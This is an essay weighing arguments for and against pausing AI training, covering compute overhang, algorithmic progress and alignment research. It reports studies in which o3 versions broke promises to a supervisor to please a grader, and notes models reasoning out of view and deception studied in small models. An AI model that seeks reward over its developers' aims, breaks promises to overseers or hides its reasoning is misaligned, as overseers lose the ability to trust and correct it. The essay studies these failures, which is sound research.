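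Evidence since then gives some support to each side. Epoch AI reports that additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, then slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year. New models apparently drew money into hardware, and a pause would remove that stimulus. But by 2026 companies needed huge numbers of chips just to run the models they already had. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. So chip makers would probably keep most of their customers during a pause that covered only training.

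This scarcity also means that the new chips would be in use during a pause. To train a much larger model afterwards, a laboratory would have to take chips away from paying users or outbid other buyers. It might well do so in a race, but the computing power added during the pause would be less readily available than one might infer from sales figures. Some hardware improvements are also of limited use for training. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

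### Algorithms that need scale

The LessWrong commenter's other factor of 64 came from algorithms. A widely used estimate is that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Three years at that rate would give a factor of about 15. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where such gains come from by removing individual improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that the rest added less than another factor of 10, for a total of under 100 at small scale.

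Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the missing gains to two innovations that help more as models grow. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Together, the two innovations account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the most important advances tend to depend on compute, though it examined only a selection of algorithms.

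This result implies that during a pause with a low compute ceiling, algorithms would improve more slowly than their historical average. Researchers might also misjudge which methods are best, as they did with the old rule for dividing compute, which was wrong partly because its inventors had derived it from models that were too small. But a method that looks only slightly better under the ceiling could be far better above it, so some of the gain would arrive with the extra compute and add to the jump.

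It is uncertain how far this applies to a pause at the current frontier. The largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would still let researchers run experiments far larger than those in which the transformer's advantage was already visible.

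### Has any other technology jumped after a pause?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI partly through historical comparisons, searched several hundred graphs for precedents. The graphs came from a database of cost and production figures with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies of technological progress. A precedent would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because an input had kept improving during the pause.

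Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and that year a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and then another pause followed. Heninger added that few people had put much money into fast cars, and that in a more important field someone might have used a jet engine sooner. Under a legal ban on large training runs, however, nobody could start early, and many well-funded companies would be waiting for the ban to end.

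Other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then returned to trend, but the stall was technical, because the next design needed three changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. A return to the 1960s trend would cut them about a millionfold, which nobody expects.

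Heninger suggests that jumps are rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the following year. Restrictions also drive away investors and talent and weaken demand for the inputs. Weaker demand would matter more for AI, which is one of the main markets for graphics chips, than it did for racing cars, which were a negligible part of the market for jet engines. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, but still regarded overhang as a plausible danger.

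The search is weaker evidence than the number of datasets suggests, because very few of those technologies seem to have gone through a pause with an outside cause while an important input kept improving. If such pauses are rare, it is unsurprising that the search found few jumps after them. Readers also proposed a case that Heninger had missed, the growth of navies after the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed. Heninger found a possible rebound for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and judged the tonnage figures too unreliable to use. The approach of war would explain much of the shipbuilding in any case. The search does show that nobody should treat a jump as the normal result of lifting a ban, but it can't settle what would happen with AI.

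### How gradual progress has been without a pause

Belrose's argument compares a jump after a pause with gradual progress without one, so it also matters how gradual that progress has been. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

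A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported that pace early in the year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. Developers reached this point through a series of models, though, not in one leap. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November was above the earlier trend but only five points above the previous best. So far, progress has been continuous, as Belrose predicted, but it has not been slow.

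AI systems themselves are probably part of the reason. METR found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It gave a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

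This acceleration weakens Belrose's comparison, because the alternative to a jump is no longer slow progress. It also makes a jump more likely than it was in 2023. A laboratory that paused now would keep models that can do much of its research, and when the pause ended, those models could help it use the stored chips quickly, even if some of its staff had left.

Progress would jump less after a slowdown than after a complete halt, as Belrose conceded. Suppose unrestricted training compute would grow fivefold a year. After three years, laboratories under a fixed ceiling would be a factor of 125 below that trend, but only a factor of about 16 below it if the ceiling doubled every year. Laboratories under the rising ceiling would also have trained larger models each year, and so would have learned some of what they could not have learned during a complete halt.

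## Would a pause slow alignment research?

Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research even before any jump in capability, because researchers confined to GPT-4 and weaker models would get little useful feedback. She thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as it could be. A pause would also interrupt gradual development, in which each model is only slightly more capable than the last and developers can use models they have already tested to help align the next one.

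People could still jailbreak GPT-4, that is, trick it into breaking its rules, but Belrose counted this as a lack of robustness rather than alignment. On this view, an assistant who sincerely tries to do what an employer wants is aligned, even if a swindler can fool the assistant. Greg Colbourn replied in a comment that the distinction makes no difference to survival, because one malicious user of a sufficiently powerful model would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether jailbreaking is a problem of robustness or alignment, nobody had solved it, and researchers could work on it without a stronger model, so they still had things to learn from GPT-4.

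Belrose also argued that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This method made language models both better behaved and far more useful. Belrose inferred that alignment research might not flourish while capability research was on hold. But a compute ceiling stops only the training of larger models. Developers could still use human feedback to train their existing models, even if that made the models more useful.

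### The years before GPT-3

As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, calling them the last "pause". Researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory, argued on LessWrong and ran small experiments. In Belrose's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later admitted that its efforts had failed, and Stuart Russell's work on assistance games, in which an AI system must learn what a person wants while helping them, turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI system's values by hand. Belrose feared that during a pause, plausible but false ideas would again become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

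Tom McGrath, who had studied what the game-playing system AlphaZero learned, shared this low opinion of the early work. McGrath would rather have one year of current progress than ten years of research from before 2018, because good models had made new experiments possible.

Chris Leong thought the early field had achieved little largely because very few people worked in it. Zach Furman agreed that early research was less useful but rejected the claim that the cause would return in a pause. Early researchers did not know what kind of system would lead to very capable AI, whereas by 2023 most expected it to come from deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Belrose told Leong that she expected research of considerably lower quality, not a literal return to pure theory. The early years are a poor guide to how much lower, because researchers then had no capable models, and in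 a pause they would have GPT-4.

Several readers checked the essay's sources. Belrose had cited a review by Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, to show that assistance games were irrelevant to deep learning. Shah replied that this did not accurately describe his view. He said that assistance games describe what an AI system should do, that deep learning is a way to make it do so, and that he had published work combining them. He did consider getting a system to do what it should a more pressing problem than specifying what that is, and he no longer spent much time on the latter. Alex Turner, whom Belrose had cited for the same claim, confirmed through another commenter that he thought assistance games were mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence".

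The commenter RobertM checked the links cited for a further claim, that the early theorists had spread misleading ideas, and found that none supported it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought that MIRI's supposed admission was partly a joke and that MIRI had wound down only one of several research programmes. These corrections leave little evidence that early theory did harm. But McGrath's comparison does not depend on the disputed links, and none of the critics showed that researchers had learned as much from theory alone as from experiments on real models.

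### How much researchers could still do

Byrnes, who was himself weakly against a pause, asked whether Belrose really believed there was nothing left to do until more capable models arrived. His own research drew on neuroscience and did not involve language models, and he could have done it in 2017. The commenter Larks thought GPT-4 gave researchers plenty to work on for about six months. Colbourn thought it could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments, and added that interpretability researchers were still trying to decipher models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. If either estimate is roughly right, a pause of the length that the March 2023 letter requested would have slowed alignment research very little. A longer pause would have slowed it more, as researchers used up the questions they could study with existing models.

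Jack Malde agreed that alignment research would suffer, but pointed out that capability research would stop too, so the ability to control AI would not fall further behind. Governments could meanwhile work out standards and regulations. On this view, the important quantity is the total alignment research completed before powerful AI arrives, which a pause can increase even if it lowers the yearly output. If researchers worked at half their usual productivity during a three-year pause, they would still gain the equivalent of a year and a half of normal research.

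They could lose that gain if progress then jumped. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that time with advanced models is worth more than time with weaker ones, and a jump would shorten the time with advanced models. In the example above, the pause sets alignment research back overall if the jump removes more than 18 months of normal work with advanced models. Stein-Perlman would have accepted a small overhang for a moderate delay, partly because he was more hopeful than Belrose that research on current models would apply to powerful ones.

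Malde's argument is strongest for a pause that covers every leading developer. He thought even a pause by the United States alone would gain time, because the country was ahead. But a US-only pause would gain less time now that Chinese models are close behind American ones.

### Whether readable networks are easy to align

Belrose also thought that alignment was likely to succeed without a pause. If so, a pause would have less benefit, but as Stein-Perlman pointed out, any damage it did to alignment research would also matter less. Belrose's optimism rested partly on the white box argument, which is that developers have full access to a neural network, whereas scientists can observe only a tiny fraction of a brain's activity, and parents and teachers have to shape children with crude rewards and punishments. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how to change each number in the network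 to improve its score on a chosen measure. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes a small change in that direction and repeats the calculation many times.

Belrose considered gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation covers the whole network. If a model secretly planned to kill its users, the plan would not help it earn good ratings. Gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that scores well, so it would almost surely make such planning less likely. Belrose cited the brain's reward system as a natural precedent, since it adjusts neural connections directly and reliably gives people traits such as empathy and parental instincts.

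Byrnes objected that being able to read a network doesn't mean understanding it. He compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, which researchers spend months studying. Belrose replied that running gradient descent costs almost nothing and is enough for adequate alignment, and that her own interpretability research was "icing on the cake". Byrnes answered that this makes networks easy to mould, which has little to do with transparency. He gave the example of a sealed box with knobs on the outside that change what it does. He also pointed out that anyone can learn how a simple thermostat works in thirty seconds, even if its dial is broken and it can't be adjusted.

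Byrnes was right about the term "white box", but the argument can still hold without it if training reliably produces the behaviour and goals that developers want. Arthur Conmy, another commenter, accepted that gradient descent acts on the whole network, but noted that it gets harder for developers to decide which behaviour to reward as models outperform the people judging them.

Interpretability researchers have since become less ambitious about understanding whole networks. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how its models work, but now focuses on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but they are not yet reliable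 enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. Its working hypothesis is that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, but in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, at least 99% were easy to interpret. A pause on larger models would not have prevented that experiment.

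Lindsey also attributes the change at Anthropic to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people learn less from reading its reasoning. As Belrose's argument implies, researchers confined to GPT-4 could not have measured this difference. But the more capable models also created the problem, and a pause would have delayed it.

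### Good behaviour and intended goals

Rafael Harth doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour was any progress on alignment, because training might teach a model to play a nicer character without giving it the goals its developers intended. Belrose answered that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations, and that researchers can test this. Harth then asked what would happen if future systems were dangerous for reasons that current ones do not show. McGrath worried that an untestable claim would justify an unlimited pause, and suggested looking for early forms of the danger, such as clumsy deception that is still detectable.

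Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's work. A model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

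To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete a programming task only by using it.

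The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This was a single run of one model family, and the results do not show how o3 behaved after safety training.

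The experiment's results still weaken the claim that gradient descent removes unwanted aims. Belrose's example of such an aim was a murder plot, which does not improve a model's score. Trying to please the grader does improve the score, so training can strengthen it. Højmark and colleagues add that it may be hard to train out, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims. Gradient descent can change every number in the network, but that helps little if both models get the same score. But seeking reward is different from secretly planning to betray people, and the experiment did not test whether training removes such plans.

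The study partly supports Belrose's view that alignment research needs capable models. The researchers used several stages of a frontier model's training, and reinforcement learning on that scale came after GPT-4, so a pause in 2023 would probably have delayed the discovery. But o3 was more than a year old when they published, so researchers were still learning from a model that developers had already surpassed. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that probably took less compute to train than GPT-4. After another group trained it to cheat on programming tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Some of this research could therefore have gone ahead under a ceiling at GPT-4's level.

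### Small models as subjects, frontier models as researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), in much smaller open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. AI agents proposed ways to correct each failure, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at its scores and tried again.

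For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers made proposals for, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

Small models were useful subjects, but the agents doing the research ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model. If governments had capped models at GPT-4's level in 2023, researchers would probably not have had such capable assistants. A pause that began now would leave those assistants available. How much a pause would slow alignment research therefore depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts.

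A second experiment fits Belrose's prediction that tested models would help align their successors. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an alignment test to 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten failures, and the two models were close in capability.

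The agents also need something to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models, and that others may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Researchers restricted to older models could miss both kinds. But Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, continued development would produce new failures faster than researchers could correct them, which is a reason to slow down.

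### Government approval for safety research

Belrose thought governments would insist on approving safety research in case it also made models more capable, and compared the resulting delays to those the Food and Drug Administration causes in American medical research. Stein-Perlman replied that most pause proposals would not require such approval, though a rule covering fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, would. He suggested regulating only the training of new base models, and perhaps fine-tuning that used more than 1e23 FLOP.

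Such a rule would exempt most of the recent experiments. A chip performing 4e14 useful operations per second completes about 7e17 in half an hour. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each on one chip would take about 1e21 FLOP in total, or 1% of the amount Stein-Perlman suggested for a single run. Højmark and colleagues trained each altered copy on about 20 million tokens. Even if o3 had a trillion parameters, training each copy would take only about 1e20 FLOP, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

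Regulators might still choose a much lower threshold. Fine-tuning on human feedback made language models far more useful and took little computing power compared with their original training, so a government that wanted to stop all gains in capability would have a reason to control fine-tuning too. Safety researchers would then face the delays that Belrose predicted. A government concerned only with larger models could leave most of their work unregulated.
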